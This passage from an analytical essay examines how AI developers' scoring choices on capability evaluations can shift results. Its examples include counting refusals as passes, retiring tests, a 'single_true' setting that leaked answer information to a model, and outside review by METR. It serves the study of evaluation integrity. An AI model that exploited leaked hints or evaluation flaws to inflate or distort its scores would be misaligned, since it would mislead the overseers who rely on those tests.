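Model C scores 48%, 56% or 65% depending on the rule, and the threshold is 60%. If its developer sees these figures before choosing a rule, the developer has an obvious reason to void the disputed tasks. The problem is hard to police because the developer could honestly defend voiding as a standard remedy for tasks that really are faulty. On a coding leaderboard, the same developer would benefit from the rule that gives the highest score.

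The simplest protection is to set the rule before seeing the scores, as in any review of faulty items, and apply it to every model. OpenAI follows earlier system cards in counting refusals as passes, which raises the score even though OpenAI has an interest in a low one. It also states this rule and reports the score without it, so readers can redo the comparison.

Retiring a test changes the rule less visibly, because it voids every item at once. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, both of which Astra passed, because they may have become too easy to show differences between models. It has retired a protein-binding test partly because a software setting contained "single_true", which revealed to some versions of the model that only one of the five candidates was right.

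Neither reason is suspicious, but the two cases are different. When a model has passed a test that is now too easy, the finding should still stand after the test is dropped, and later models should not be presumed less capable because they did not take it. Astra's score on the protein-binding test, 0% against a threshold of 30%, is harder to interpret. Each task had one right candidate out of five, so a model that always picked one at random would get about 20%. A score of zero suggests that Astra was doing something else, such as naming several candidates or none. The score may therefore reflect how the model handled an unstated number of answers more than its knowledge of proteins. A leaked hint could only have helped Astra, but that does not rule out this explanation. Readers can notice the problem because OpenAI published the results a last time with an explanation of the flaw.

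An outside evaluator can reduce the conflict of interest, though not always remove it. METR (2026) did an unpaid assessment for Anthropic of Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence.

Developers can reply that this gives too much weight to individual items, because they do not base their decisions on a single score. METR's evidence on Mythos 5.1 included results on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff and a few tests of its own. METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the next model, Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research and development. A single faulty task is unlikely to change a conclusion like that.

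Anthropic likewise based its decision about novel weapons on a written judgement. Experts worked with Mythos 5.1 on attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given a model the top rating, which is for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Reviewers also found that the model rarely produced new ideas and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. These observations don't depend on an answer key.

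The reply is right about isolated errors, which tend to cancel out over many sources of evidence, but it is much weaker for errors that all point the same way. Counting Astra's refusals as passes raised its score on all four of OpenAI's tests, by between 4 and 27 points. If OpenAI had counted them as failures, adding more biology tests would have repeated the bias. Strict tests could do the same across a large set of coding benchmarks. A written judgement also gives its author more freedom than a scoring rule does, because readers cannot see how much weight each piece of evidence received. Of the three chemistry experts whose ratings Anthropic describes, one gave Mythos 5.1 a 0, while the other two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and whoever wrote the judgement had to decide how to weigh that disagreement.

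Developers who say the disputed items are unimportant could test that claim. They would count those items, refusals and crashed runs first as passes and then as failures, and record whether their conclusion changes. Astra exceeds two or three thresholds, depending on how refusals are treated. OpenAI would very likely have treated it as a high biological risk either way, since it describes that decision as precautionary. If so, the disputed results made no difference, and OpenAI could say so in one sentence. If a developer's conclusion did change, the items would matter, and the developer would know which ones to repair first.
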